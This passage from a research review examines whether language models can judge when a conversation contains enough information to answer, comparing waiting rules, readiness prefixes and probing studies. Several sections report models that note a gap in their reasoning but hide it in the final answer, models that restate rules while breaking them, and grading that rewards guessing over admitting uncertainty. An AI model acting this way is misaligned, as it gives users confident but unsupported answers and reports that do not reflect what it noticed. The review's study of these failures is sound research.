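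So only four of the individual changes, Granite's gain and the three Llama losses, are well above the noise. They show that a waiting instruction can help one model a great deal and seriously harm another, but they are too few to predict which will happen with an untested model.

### The missing tests on leading models

All these results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and from open models with at most 14 billion parameters. The researchers tried the waiting rule and the readiness prefix only on school maths. There appears to be no published test of a hint, waiting rule or readiness prefix on any leading 2026 model.

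Such a test would be worthwhile because newer models still have room to improve. GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 both lost accuracy when Li and colleagues gave them requests in pieces. More capable models may also follow a complicated rule more reliably than an 8-billion-parameter model does. But the age of the models cannot fully explain the poor results so far, since the ITMO team tested recent models and three of the four still failed to improve.

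The closest evidence on more capable models comes from a different kind of test. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and several open models on problems with missing values. In one part, the models had to pick the smallest set of values that would settle the answer. Telling them exactly how many values were missing improved their choices only slightly. That is more information than any of the waiting instructions contains, since the hint only tells the model that something may be missing. The result does not show how these models would behave under a waiting rule, but it gives little reason to expect a general warning to help much.

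*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) also casts doubt on general prompts. It found that models relying on prompting alone either asked for clarification on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Like the Stanford researchers, Li, Wu and Meng were proposing a training method, so they had little reason to look for the best prompt.

A more specific prompt can do better. In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026) add guidelines to the system prompt that state what a given type of request must specify, such as a function's exact return value. They report gains of about 33 points on incomplete programming problems and 14 points on maths problems with missing information. They tested Qwen3 32B and GPT-4.1-mini, which are not leading models either. Unlike the hint,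 the waiting rule and the readiness prefix, the guidelines tell the model which details to look for.

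## Whether a model can tell that it has enough information

A hint, a waiting rule or a readiness prefix can only work if the model can judge whether the conversation contains enough information to answer. The model may misjudge this because it overlooks something the question plainly requires, or because nothing in the conversation shows that anything is missing. In the second case, even a very careful model will answer too early.

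### A definition of sufficiency

Huang and colleagues describe a problem as a set of variables, some with known values, and a set of rules that connect them. The user wants to know the value of one variable, Y. They define the information as sufficient if Y has the same value in every complete assignment of values that fits the rules and the known values. If two or more values of Y remain possible, the problem is underspecified.

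Suppose a user has given the purchase price of Josh's house and the 150% rise, but not the cost of the repairs, R. The profit is $120,000 − R, so Ω contains a different profit for every possible R, and the information is insufficient.

How much information a model needs can depend on the answers it gets. In one of the paper's examples, an animal that can swim may be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. If it has gills, it is a shark and no more questions are needed, but identifying a penguin takes three questions. A fixed list of required details can therefore be right for one user and too long for another.

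The definition takes the variables and rules as given, but a chat model usually has to work them out from the user's messages. Some missing information is a visible gap, meaning a quantity the question plainly needs. For example, the word "profit" is enough to show that calculating Josh's profit requires a purchase price.

An unannounced condition is a fact that changes the answer, but nothing in the conversation shows that it is missing. The repairs to Josh's house are nearly such a condition, although a careful model might ask about other costs. Huang and colleagues point out that an underspecified request may contain no clue about the missing information, unlike an ambiguous request, which contains its competing readings. The model can assume a value without saying so, and the mistake may only show up in the final answer.

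### The snowball problem

The snowball problem from Laban and colleagues contains a clearer example. The table lists its five pieces in their original order and adds what a model would do if it perfectly obeyed the waiting rule from *Found in Conversation*.

| Message | What the user says | Visible gap | What the waiting rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight | Number of snowballs wanted, speed | Wait |
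| 2 | The fight is with his sister | Number wanted, speed | Wait |
| 3 | Jay makes 20 an hour | Number wanted | Wait |
| 4 | He wants 60 | None | Answer: 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours |
| 5 | Two melt every 15 minutes | None | Answer: 60 ÷ (20 − 8) = 5 hours |

After the fourth message, the problem no longer has a visible gap, so the rule's last clause requires an answer. A model that obeys the rule perfectly must therefore answer too early and get it wrong, however capable it is. This conclusion is inferred from the wording of the rule and the problem, not from an experiment.

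The definition of sufficiency helps explain why. If the only rule is that time equals the number of snowballs divided by the hourly rate, the information is sufficient after the fourth message, because every member of Ω has a time of three hours. Further values could only remove members from Ω, so they could not change the answer. The fifth message changes the answer because it replaces the rule. Jay now has to divide the number of snowballs by the hourly rate minus the hourly loss.

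One could instead treat the hourly loss as a variable from the start. The job would then take three hours with no loss, 3.75 hours with a loss of four snowballs an hour, and five hours with a loss of eight, so the information after the fourth message would be insufficient. But by the same reasoning, any breaks Jay takes, help from a friend and snowballs his sister steals would be variables too. A model that waited until the user had settled all of these would never answer. It has to assume that some things are as usual, even though this assumption is sometimes wrong.

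The order of the messages also matters, and Laban and colleagues allow any order after the first piece. If the last four came in random order, the melting would come after both the speed and the target one time in three. In the other cases, the speed or the target would still be visibly missing when the user mentioned the melting, so the model would wait, and the same rule would lead it to answer five hours on its first attempt.

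Researchers who label conversations as complete or incomplete have to decide which details a solver would normally assume. When Kamiński and colleagues checked their lists of necessary facts, they flagged 27% of the maths items and 23% of the coding items, but only 0.4% of the data descriptions. They flagged items mostly because the lists included details that a solver would assume anyway.

By that standard, a message saying that no snowballs melt would be unnecessary, while one saying that two melt every 15 minutes is necessary. Whether the model needs the message about melting therefore depends on what the message says, and the model has to answer or wait before receiving it. The labels are a reasonable record of when the final answer became fixed, but using them to test judgement counts some errors that no reader of the conversation could have avoided.

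### Looking for the answer inside the model

While a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Kamiński and colleagues tested whether simple classifiers could detect missing information from these numbers. Each classifier takes a weighted sum of the numbers and turns it into a probability. The classifiers use the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model writes its reply. With a readiness prefix, a model that doesn't reason first also has to choose its label at this point.

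The researchers measured the classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random incomplete case a higher score for missing information than a random complete case. An AUROC of 1 means the incomplete case always scores higher, 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value below 0.5 means the complete case tends to score higher.

The classifiers did well on single questions, with an average AUROC between 0.94 and 0.98, depending on the model, when tested on the same kind of question they were trained on. A classifier trained on one set of maths problems with missing quantities also worked on another set, with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.97. So when a maths problem comes in a single message, the hidden states contain usable information about whether a quantity is missing.

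The same classifiers failed when the researchers applied them to conversations without retraining. Depending on the model, they classified the information as sufficient one to two turns early in 74% to 98% of conversations, a large error because the conversations had only three to five turns. In the middle and late layers, where the classifiers are strongest on single questions, their AUROCs were between 0.20 and 0.55 for three of the four models. Their scores for missing information were often higher after the conversation was complete than before.

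This may help explain why the abstain prompt improved all four models on single questions, while the ask-when-unsure prompt helped only Granite in conversations. If a model represents a gap in a question differently from a gap in an unfinished conversation, success with the first is weak evidence of success with the second. The model's own replies may be part of the difficulty. When the researchers removed them from Granite's conversations, the best AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.83.

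Kamiński and colleagues then trained new classifiers on the conversations themselves, and these reached high AUROCs of 0.925 to 0.935. But a predictor given only the fraction of the conversation that had passed, and none of its content, reached 0.934. Information accumulates as a conversation goes on, so it is usually incomplete in early turns and complete in late ones.

A fairer test compares complete and incomplete conversations only at the same turn, for example after the third message. The table shows how well different predictors did on this test.

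| What the predictor uses | AUROC at the same turn |
|---|---|
| Turn number, number of facts so far, length of the text and type of task | 0.68 |
| Which words appear in the user's messages, and how often | 0.79 |
| The model's hidden states | 0.79–0.81 |
| Turn number, length of the text, type of task and total number of turns | 0.89 |

The hidden states were hardly better predictors than word counts. The word-count classifier does no arithmetic and doesn't understand what the words mean, so its success suggests that the benchmark's wording contains clues to the correct label. The hidden states may contain a real estimate of how much the task requires, but this comparison can't separate such an estimate from those clues.

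The best predictor had access to the total number of turns in the conversation. A model in a real conversation doesn't have this information, which it would need to foresee an unannounced condition. Someone who knew that the snowball conversation had five messages would know after the fourth that another was coming.

In one of the published conversations, about Maria's muffins, Qwen3.5-9B answers that Maria will raise $144, then corrects this to $108 once she mentions the donation. Before she mentioned it, a classifier trained on other conversations estimated a 35% probability that information was missing. Afterwards the estimate rose to 40%, even though nothing was missing any more.

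The classifier results don't establish what a model can judge. The classifiers detect only information that a weighted sum of the hidden states can extract, but a model might use those states in more complicated ways or work out what is missing while it writes. A successful classifier also doesn't show that the model uses the information. The conversation tests covered only four fairly small models. When the dialogue-trained classifier was used to decide whether the model should answer, it still missed between 10% and 32% of the incomplete turns.

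### How well models count what is missing

Huang and colleagues used models' behaviour to test whether they can tell when they have enough information. Their benchmark has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and the guessing game Twenty Questions. In most of them, several values have been removed, and at each turn the model may ask for one value or give its final answer. It therefore has to decide when to stop asking.

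In the logic problems, the model receives some facts about a woman called Alice and a list of rules, such as that she is smart if she is plain and proud. It has to find out whether she is smart, and it can ask whether she has some other trait. A program answers in line with the rules but reveals as little as it can.

The main measure is whether the model had enough information when the conversation ended, regardless of whether its answer was right. This matters because models often guess correctly. On an existing set of multiple-choice medical cases, Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, chose the right option about 60% to 70% of the time from the incomplete first description alone, and 86% to 91% of the time from the full description.

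Before any questioning began, the researchers asked models how many facts about Alice were missing. The models replied that nothing was missing in only 0.6% of the problems, but they were much worse at giving the correct number. GPT-5 gave the right number in 93.5% of problems with one missing fact, 50% with two and 25.5% with three. When two facts were missing, the models on average guessed too low more than four times as often as too high.

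A model that underestimates how much information it is missing will tend to stop asking questions too soon. The next table, calculated from the published rates, shows when models stopped asking in the logic problems with three missing facts. The first column also includes any conversations that reached the ten-turn limit without enough information.

| Model (logic, three missing facts) | Stopped before sufficiency | Stopped exactly at sufficiency | Kept asking after sufficiency |
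|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.5% | 14.0% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.2% | 6.8% | 79.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B, high reasoning effort | 18.2% | 8.5% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.0% | 9.0% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.5% | 13.5% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 9.0% | 29.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 72.5% | 4.2% | 23.3% |

None of these models stopped at the right moment in more than 14% of conversations. GPT-5 rarely answered too early, but mostly because it kept asking questions after it had enough information. That is a sensible way to avoid guessing when extra questions do little harm, but it does not show that the model could tell when it had enough. When the two Gemini models mistimed their answers, they mostly answered too early.

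Gemini 3 Flash still gave the right answer in 67.5% of these conversations, although it had enough information in only 40.5%. The questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing at random in the remaining conversations would have brought its accuracy to about 70%. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the premature answers.

The models were much better at judging whether they had enough information in simple maths problems, where the equations show which quantities are missing. When one quantity was missing, all six models tested on these problems, including the small Qwen3-4B, obtained it at least 98% of the time and almost never asked for more than they needed. Recent models seem to handle such simple gaps well when they are given the equations.

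Some models had more trouble with longer chains of calculation. On a more complex set of maths problems with three missing quantities, GPT-5-mini always got enough information, while Qwen3-30B did so 25.8% of the time and asked fewer than one question on average. Success in one subject also did not carry over to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro got enough information in 38% of the logic problems with three missing facts, but in 88.3% of comparable problems about the final state of a network of genes. GPT-5 did better on the logic problems (95.5%) than on the gene problems (80.2%).

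A developer therefore can't assume that a model that waits correctly in one kind of task will do so in another. The study also covers only the easier part of the problem. In its maths, logic and gene problems, the model has all the rules, so careful reasoning could always reveal whether a value is missing. Huang and colleagues leave missing rules and unknown constraints to future work, and the melting snowballs example falls into that category.

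### Making models ask more questions

The prompt for the logic problems already works much like a waiting instruction. It tells the model that the initial facts are insufficient, that it must ask questions before it can answer correctly, and that it should not guess. The early stops in the table happened despite these instructions.

The reminder had some effect. When the researchers removed it, Qwen3-4B gathered enough information 14.1 points less often in the logic problems, while the other three models showed no significant change. In the gene problems, the rate fell by 13.7 points for Qwen3-30B, 8 points for Qwen3-4B and 5 points for gpt-oss-20B, and again did not measurably change for GPT-5-mini. Telling a weaker model that it lacks information can make it ask for more, but doesn't help it recognise when it has enough.

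In a further test, the researchers gave four models logic problems with three missing facts and rejected any answer that came before the third question. The models chose their own questions and could stop asking after three, even if they had asked the wrong ones.

| Model | Reached sufficiency, normal | Reached sufficiency, forced asking | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.0% | 65.7% | +9.7 |
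| Qwen3-30B | 27.5% | 53.2% | +25.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B, high reasoning effort | 81.8% | 82.5% | +0.7 (not significant) |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8% | 88.7% | +2.9 (not significant) |

The two Qwen models could evidently find more of the missing facts than they normally asked for, so part of their problem was stopping too soon. But Qwen3-30B still lacked sufficient information in almost half of its conversations, because asking three questions doesn't help much if they are the wrong ones. The other two models seldom stopped before the third question, judging by how little their average number of questions changed, so there was little early stopping for the test to correct.

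The Qwen models also asked more questions than the new minimum can explain. Huang and colleagues suggest that a rejected answer signals that the information is insufficient, and that the model becomes more cautious afterwards. They regard the gains as an ability that correction can bring out, rather than as evidence that the models judge sufficiency well by themselves. A system prompt can't provide the same correction, because the test relied on a program with access to the number of missing facts, and a developer who had that number for every request would have little need for the model's judgement.

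### What this means for a readiness label

With a readiness prefix, the model writes down whether it has enough information, which is the judgement these studies tried to measure. A direct test would compare each READY: YES or READY: NO with whether the model actually had enough information at that turn. The counting test in Huang and colleagues' study is close to a direct test for the start of a conversation. The models almost never replied that nothing was missing, so they would probably have written READY: NO for nearly all of those problems.

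That result is less impressive than it seems, because every problem in the test lacked some information. A model that always wrote READY: NO would have scored perfectly. A test of the label also needs conversations that contain all the necessary information, where READY: NO is wrong.

The stopping results include both kinds of error, if each further question counts as an unwritten NO and each final answer as an unwritten YES. Qwen3-30B answered too early in most of the logic problems with three missing facts, and GPT-5 usually answered late. Writing the label out might improve a model's judgement by making it check at every turn, or worsen it by forcing the model to commit early. The stopping results can't show which effect is stronger, because the models didn't write the label.

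Each check also gives the model another chance to fail. Suppose it wrongly writes READY: YES in one out of ten incomplete turns. The snowball conversation has four incomplete turns, so if the errors are independent, the probability of at least one premature answer is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. In practice, an error is more likely on the fourth turn than on the other three, because everything visible in the conversation suggests that the information is complete.

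When a model answers NO, the facts it identifies as missing may matter more than the label. Huang and colleagues searched the reasoning that models wrote before their first question in the logic problems. General remarks that more information was necessary had practically no relation to whether the model later reached sufficiency, but models that named the right facts were more likely to reach it. For each standard deviation increase in the share of necessary facts among those the model considered asking about, the odds of reaching sufficiency were about 1.7 times as high, after adjusting for the model and the difficulty of the problem.

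This correlation may partly reflect that the right facts are easier to spot in some problems. Still, it suggests a weakness in the readiness prefix, which doesn't require the model to identify what is missing. Adding that requirement would show whether the model had found a real gap, although the model might still go on to answer.

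## Why a model that notices a gap may answer anyway

A model can notice that information is missing and still answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures separately whether models detect missing information and whether they then decline to answer. In one of its examples, Jenny gives a third of a pizza to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices, and the question is how many slices are left. The answer depends on how many slices the pizza had, which the problem doesn't state. A model may point this out in its chain of thought, then assume 12 slices and answer three.

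### How often models act on what they notice

The researchers tested two open reasoning models on single questions with missing information, in subjects from maths to medicine. Another language model judged whether each response recognised that something was missing (detection) and whether the final reply declined to answer (abstention). Five people labelled 300 responses for each judgement, and the judging model agreed with them about 96% of the time.

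| Model and method (% of incomplete questions) | Detected the gap | Declined to answer | Declined, as a share of detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, unchanged | 45.3 | 18.6 | 41.1 |
| with a check-first prompt | 56.5 | 52.7 | 93.3 |
| with ordinary reinforcement learning | 64.7 | 52.7 | 81.4 |
| with judge-then-solve training | 88.7 | 88.5 | 99.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, unchanged | 52.9 | 21.1 | 40.0 |
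| with a check-first prompt | 72.8 | 65.8 | 90.4 |
| with ordinary reinforcement learning | 69.4 | 63.6 | 91.7 |
| with judge-then-solve training | 72.9 | 72.4 | 99.3 |

The last column is the second divided by the first. This assumes that a model declines only when it has detected the gap, and a manual check of 200 replies in which the model declined found no exceptions.

Both unchanged models answered about 60% of the questions in which they had detected a gap. These answers make up about a third of the DeepSeek model's unsupported answers and 40% of Qwen3's. In the rest, the model did not detect the gap, so poor detection is still the larger problem.

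The human annotators counted a model as having detected a gap even when the signs were only implicit. A model that writes "the number of slices isn't given, so probably eight" has detected the gap without concluding that the question has no answer. Some of the models may therefore have raised a doubt and dismissed it, rather than answering after concluding that the question had no answer.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at these doubts in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. They gave five reasoning models hard, unanswerable maths problems, with a prompt that banned extra assumptions and told the models to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. The models gave that reply for only 17% to 54% of the problems. In some of the failures the model invented an answer, and in others it reasoned in circles until it reached the length limit.

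The researchers then interrupted the failed attempts at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular cases, the model could then correctly reply "I don't know". Measured by the probabilities of its words, it was less confident in this reply than when it declined without being interrupted. This is consistent with the model having a doubt that is too weak to end its reasoning.

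At the same points, Liu and colleagues also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and the models often explained it correctly. This result is less convincing because the models had been told that the problem was unanswerable and may not have reached that conclusion by themselves.

### Judging before solving

Gu and colleagues propose judge-then-solve training, which makes the model decide whether a question is answerable before it tries to solve it. The model must begin its chain of thought by briefly listing what the question gives and what it needs. It then checks for anything missing and labels the question ANSWERABLE or UNANSWERABLE. If the label is UNANSWERABLE, the model must stop reasoning and decline to answer. This resembles a readiness prefix, except that the model writes out its assessment before it commits to a label.

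The researchers first trained the models on 1,091 examples of this format. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several responses to a question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Responses earned points for following the format, giving a final reply that matched the verdict, and reaching the right outcome. A response gained a point for declining an incomplete question and lost one for declining a complete question.

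After training, both models declined almost every time they detected a gap. This is partly a result of the method, since a model can't go on to guess if its chain of thought ends at UNANSWERABLE. Qwen3 was hardly better at detecting gaps after training than with the check-first prompt (72.9% against 72.8%), so training did better than the prompt because the model more often acted on the gaps it detected. The DeepSeek model also became much better at detecting gaps.

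To isolate the effect of the opening verdict, the researchers trained versions with similar examples and rewards but without the judge-then-solve format. When these versions detected a gap, they declined to answer 90.0% and 88.7% of the time. The format seems to account for roughly the last ten percentage points, although the researchers ran each kind of training only once.

The training reduced the share of complete questions that the models answered correctly, from 91.8% to 86.8% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen3. This was partly because the models now declined some questions they could have answered.

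### Models that could ask but seldom did

In a conversation, a model that notices a problem can also ask about it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pictures and requests that contained a hidden flaw. For example, a request to put away "the computer" came with a picture showing several computers on a desk. In other cases the object was absent, the page contradicted itself, or the task was impossible. The study compared the models' normal behaviour with their behaviour under two prompts, one that let them choose whether to ask a question or answer, and one that required them to ask a question first.

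| Model (%) | Handled the flaw, normal prompt | Asked when free to choose | Questions that addressed the flaw | Handled the flaw when free to choose | Handled the flaw, question compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 31.5 | 13.8 | 98.9 | 32.8 | 94.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.4 | 52.4 | 97.4 | 58.2 | 96.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.5 | 58.3 | 85.0 | 53.4 | 62.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.5 | 91.1 | 87.9 | 80.3 | 66.9 |
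| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 10.2 | 64.1 | 39.4 | 25.2 | 49.7 |

o3 asked a question in fewer than one case in seven, though when it did ask, the question was almost always the right one. Allowing it to ask therefore raised its score by only 1.3 points, while requiring it to ask raised the score by 63 points. The smaller InternVL2.5-8B, which already asked readily, did worse when it was required to ask.

The order to ask a question may have led o3 to look for flaws it would otherwise have missed, since it implied that something needed clarifying. The result therefore doesn't prove that o3 had already noticed those flaws. Every request in the test had a flaw, so the results can't show how many needless questions the order would cause with ordinary requests. The 94.6% figure counts relevant questions and doesn't measure whether o3 went on to complete the task.

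Another part of the study gives better evidence that models notice flaws without mentioning them. The researchers had the models write their reasoning and their answer in separate sections, and scored each for whether it identified the flaw. GPT-4o identified it in 40.9% of its reasoning sections but only 17.7% of its answers. For o3 the gap was 14.5 percentage points, nearly all of it from pages that contradicted themselves. The four open models had almost no gap. When they didn't mention a flaw in the answer, they usually hadn't mentioned it in the reasoning either.

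### An instruction to step in only if necessary

Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied a similar decision in *AI Assistants Overassist*. A model acted as a teacher while a weaker model, the student, worked on a problem. The teacher had the correct solution and saw the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time. After each piece, it could wait or send one help message, which ended the exercise. The missing information was the rest of the student's work.

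On code-debugging problems, GPT-5.2 stepped in every time, after an average of 50.5 characters, although the student would have solved 45% of these problems without help. When the sentence "Only intervene if truly necessary" was added, GPT-5.2 still stepped in every time, after an average of 51.5 characters. A longer version, which explained that the student should learn to reason independently, made no difference either.

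When the teacher could see the student's complete reasoning, final answer, and whether the answer was correct before deciding whether to intervene, the average intervention rate across four models and three subjects fell from 0.90 to 0.54. The models intervened less than 3% of the time when the student was right. So they can hold back when they know that help is unnecessary. Telling them to help "if truly necessary" doesn't tell them whether it is, and GPT-5.2 seems to have assumed by default that it was.

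This condition also replaced a series of decisions with a single one, which gives a model fewer chances to step in. That can't explain GPT-5.2's result, because the model stepped in at almost the first chance it had.

But limited information doesn't fully explain why the models help early. On 30 brain teasers, people who saw the reasoning in the same small pieces stepped in 74% of the time, on average almost three quarters of the way through. The models stepped in 94% of the time, about a quarter of the way through. Models also differ in how often they step in. Gemini 3 Flash helped with only 37% of the maths problems. Teo and colleagues tested the changed wording only with GPT-5.2 and only on code, so a more hesitant model might have responded to it.

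### Grading that gives nothing for "I cannot tell yet"

One proposed cause is that tests and training reward answers and give no credit for admitting uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) makes this argument mathematically. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p, so guessing scores better on average than declining whenever p is above zero.

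If a wrong answer loses c points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − c(1 − p), so guessing beats declining only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. The same paper reviews influential benchmarks and finds only one, WildBench, that gives even minimal credit for indicating uncertainty.

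The proof shows which behaviour this grading favours. It doesn't show that the grading made any particular model answer too soon.

In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took models that had already had some supervised training and gave them reinforcement learning on complete problems only, rewarding correct final answers. They then tested the models on 274 problems with a missing or faulty premise. They scored asking about the premise highest, followed by giving a formula with the unknown left in, then declining to answer, and finally inventing values.

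On this test, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 22.8 to 8.7 and Qwen3-14B's from 29.2 to 5.3, while both became much better at ordinary maths. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose slightly, from only 3.3 to 6.2, so the training didn't harm every model. On two other sets of unanswerable problems, Qwen3-8B's broader score also fell, but a simpler measure that counts only "I don't know" replies rose slightly, from 72.6 to 74.1 and from 45.8 to 52.1. The training clearly made Qwen3-8B's responses to incomplete problems less useful, but it is less clear that it made the model less willing to decline.

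Changing the reward can reverse the effect. When Tong and colleagues also trained on incomplete problems and rewarded questions, conditional answers and refusals, Qwen3-8B scored 51.7. Both of Gu and colleagues' models also declined far more often after ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for declining. These experiments are evidence that rewards can strengthen or weaken the tendency to answer incomplete questions, but they don't show which part of training gave GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 the same tendency.

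### Rewards for the next reply

A related explanation is that training scores each reply separately, not the conversation as a whole. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing Josh's profit now and a 70% chance of getting it right after the user has given all the figures. If only the next reply counts, a guess scores 0.1 on average and a question scores 0. If the model can answer only once in the conversation and is scored on that answer, guessing now still scores 0.1 on average, but waiting scores 0.7.

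The explanation is plausible, and some researchers have designed training around it. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that language models often answer one plausible reading of an ambiguous question, and lists methods that use later turns or rewards over several turns to correct this. But a successful method doesn't prove that the original training caused the problem. To test that directly, researchers could train the same model twice on the same conversations, once with a reward for the next reply and once with a reward for the final outcome.

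Tong and colleagues' results also show that grading single replies doesn't have to discourage questions. Their training never continued the conversation after the model asked something, yet the model learned to ask more because a good question earned the highest reward. The grading criteria may matter more than the number of turns graded.

### Whether the system prompt fades

The third proposed cause is that an instruction in the system prompt loses influence as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds. Li's group hypothesized that as text accumulates, models give the system prompt less attention, meaning less weight when they compute each new word.

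Experiments show that compliance declines over a long conversation. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 50-turn conversations in which the user set one rule at the start, such as a ban on pronouns. Compliance fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost no more than 12%. When the user replaced the rule every five or ten turns, compliance with each new rule returned to about the first-turn level. A model can therefore still follow a rule it has just received, even late in a long conversation.

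The age of the old rule may not be the only reason for the decline. If a model has already broken that rule, the conversation contains its own bad examples, which isn't the case for a new rule. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) found that spoken-dialogue models kept following early instructions in longer conversations when the researchers supplied earlier replies that already complied. The paper suggests that the models imitated those replies. If so, one premature answer could make another more likely, even with a waiting rule in place.

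A model may also break a rule that it can still restate. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) defines a "knows-but-violates" rate, which measures how often a model can restate its constraints with at least 80% accuracy but stretches or breaks one in its final proposal. The test's system prompt tells models to keep track of the constraints. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) summarises the finding as models accurately restating constraints while violating them.

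In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) used training to separate remembering rules from obeying them. Their simulated users added, changed and withdrew formatting rules over four to eight turns. Llama-3.1-8B followed 88.7% of the current rules in the first turn and 65.3% in the eighth. A system prompt that told the model to write out the current rules before each answer lowered overall compliance from 79.3% to 58.7%, and the model's list was correct only 0.3% of the time.

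After training, the list was correct in about 92% of turns on familiar kinds of rules, but the model followed withdrawn rules 25.8% of the time, up from 11.0% before training. A further stage of training, on pairs of good and bad responses, reduced this to 4.2%. A model can therefore keep an accurate record of what it should do and still not act on it, so it might also write a correct READY: NO and then answer anyway.

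The decline may level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) proposes that drift fluctuates within limits instead of growing steadily. But recent models still break earlier instructions. In a case from *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), a user told GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product above $50, and eight turns later it recommended headphones for $349.

Fading is a poor explanation for most failures in sharded conversations, which are usually much shorter than the conversations in the fading experiments. In four of the six tasks that Laban and colleagues used, models mostly attempted an answer in the first turn, before anything could fade. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) found that ten models handled clarification worse as dialogues became deeper, but a deeper dialogue also gives the model more information to combine. Most of the fading experiments used rules about format or content that apply in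 the same way at every turn. A waiting rule requires the model to change its behaviour at the right moment, so adherence to it could decline at a quite different rate.

### A default that a stronger prompt can shift

A more optimistic view is that answering at once is only a default, and the usual instructions are too weak to change it. The best evidence is the check-first prompt that Gu and colleagues used to tell models to verify that they had all the necessary information before reasoning, and to state explicitly if anything was missing. Without any training, the rate at which models declined to answer after detecting a gap rose from about 40% to more than 90%. Accuracy on complete questions fell by 2.7 and 3.5 points, a smaller loss than with judge-then-solve training.

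The prompt also improved detection, but by less. If the DeepSeek model had detected gaps as often as before but acted on them at the new rate, it would have declined 42% of the incomplete questions instead of 19%. Better detection brought the total to 53%. For Qwen3, the same calculation gives a rise from 21% to 48%, and better detection brought the total to 66%. Most of the improvement in both models therefore came from acting on gaps they could already detect, and the remaining failures were mainly gaps they didn't detect.

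Yan and colleagues also tried a system prompt that described the model as cautious and put correctness above compliance. It raised the scores of o3 and GPT-4o by about 15 points, far more than o3 gained from permission to ask a question, but both models still missed about half of the flaws.

Other prompts had little success. Qwen3-8B scored only 9.6 on Tong and colleagues' test when a prompt asked it to express its uncertainty, compared with 51.7 after they trained it. They acknowledge that a stronger prompt might do better. Liu and colleagues' prompt offered "I don't know" as a reply, but four of the five models they tested still failed to use it for most of the unanswerable problems.

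The wording may explain some of this difference. The check-first prompt and the compulsory question both require a definite step before the answer. "Only if truly necessary" and "if you need more information" let the model judge whether the instruction applies, and a model that tends to answer will usually judge that it doesn't.

But requiring a step isn't always enough. The readiness prefix also requires one, yet it lowered the accuracy of three of the five models in *Found in Conversation*. Unlike those models, the ones Gu and colleagues used could reason before committing to a decision, and they handled only single questions, where declining ends the task.

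## When the model keeps waiting after everything has been said

A model over-defers when it still withholds its answer after the user has said everything needed. This is the opposite of answering too early, and an instruction that reduces one error can increase the other.

A model may keep waiting for a detail that the answer doesn't need. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Steve, who wants to know how many vines he needs to grow his cherry tomatoes. He eats six a day, twice as many as his girlfriend, and each vine produces three a week. Together they eat 63 a week, so he needs 21 vines. Before the user mentions the yield, the model lists the information it is missing, including the number of vines per plant. The user never supplies that number because the answer doesn't depend on it. The model drops the requirement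 and correctly answers 21, but it would never have answered if it had waited for everything on its list.

The end of a conversation can also be hard to recognise, since the user doesn't always announce it. If the waiting rule includes a notice that details will arrive gradually, the model has a reason to expect another message. The model may also copy its earlier replies, in which it put off answering.

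### Why waiting can lower a score

The best-attempt scoring that Laban and colleagues use favours models that answer often. In *Found in Conversation*, which scores the same way, conversations last about 5.3 turns on average, so a model that always answers gets about five attempts, while one that waits for the last detail gets one. If the waiting model then asks another question instead of answering, it scores zero, because the simulated user has nothing left to reveal.

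Extra attempts help more when the answer is easier to guess. If each of four premature answers had a 5% chance of being right, the model would solve 19% of the problems before it had all the information. The chance is probably lower for most maths problems and much higher for yes-or-no questions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the usual measure of success in sharded conversations encourages models to answer at every turn, even without enough information.

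With a readiness prefix, a correct answer after READY: NO also scores zero, so a low score may come from wrong labels as well as wrong or missing answers.

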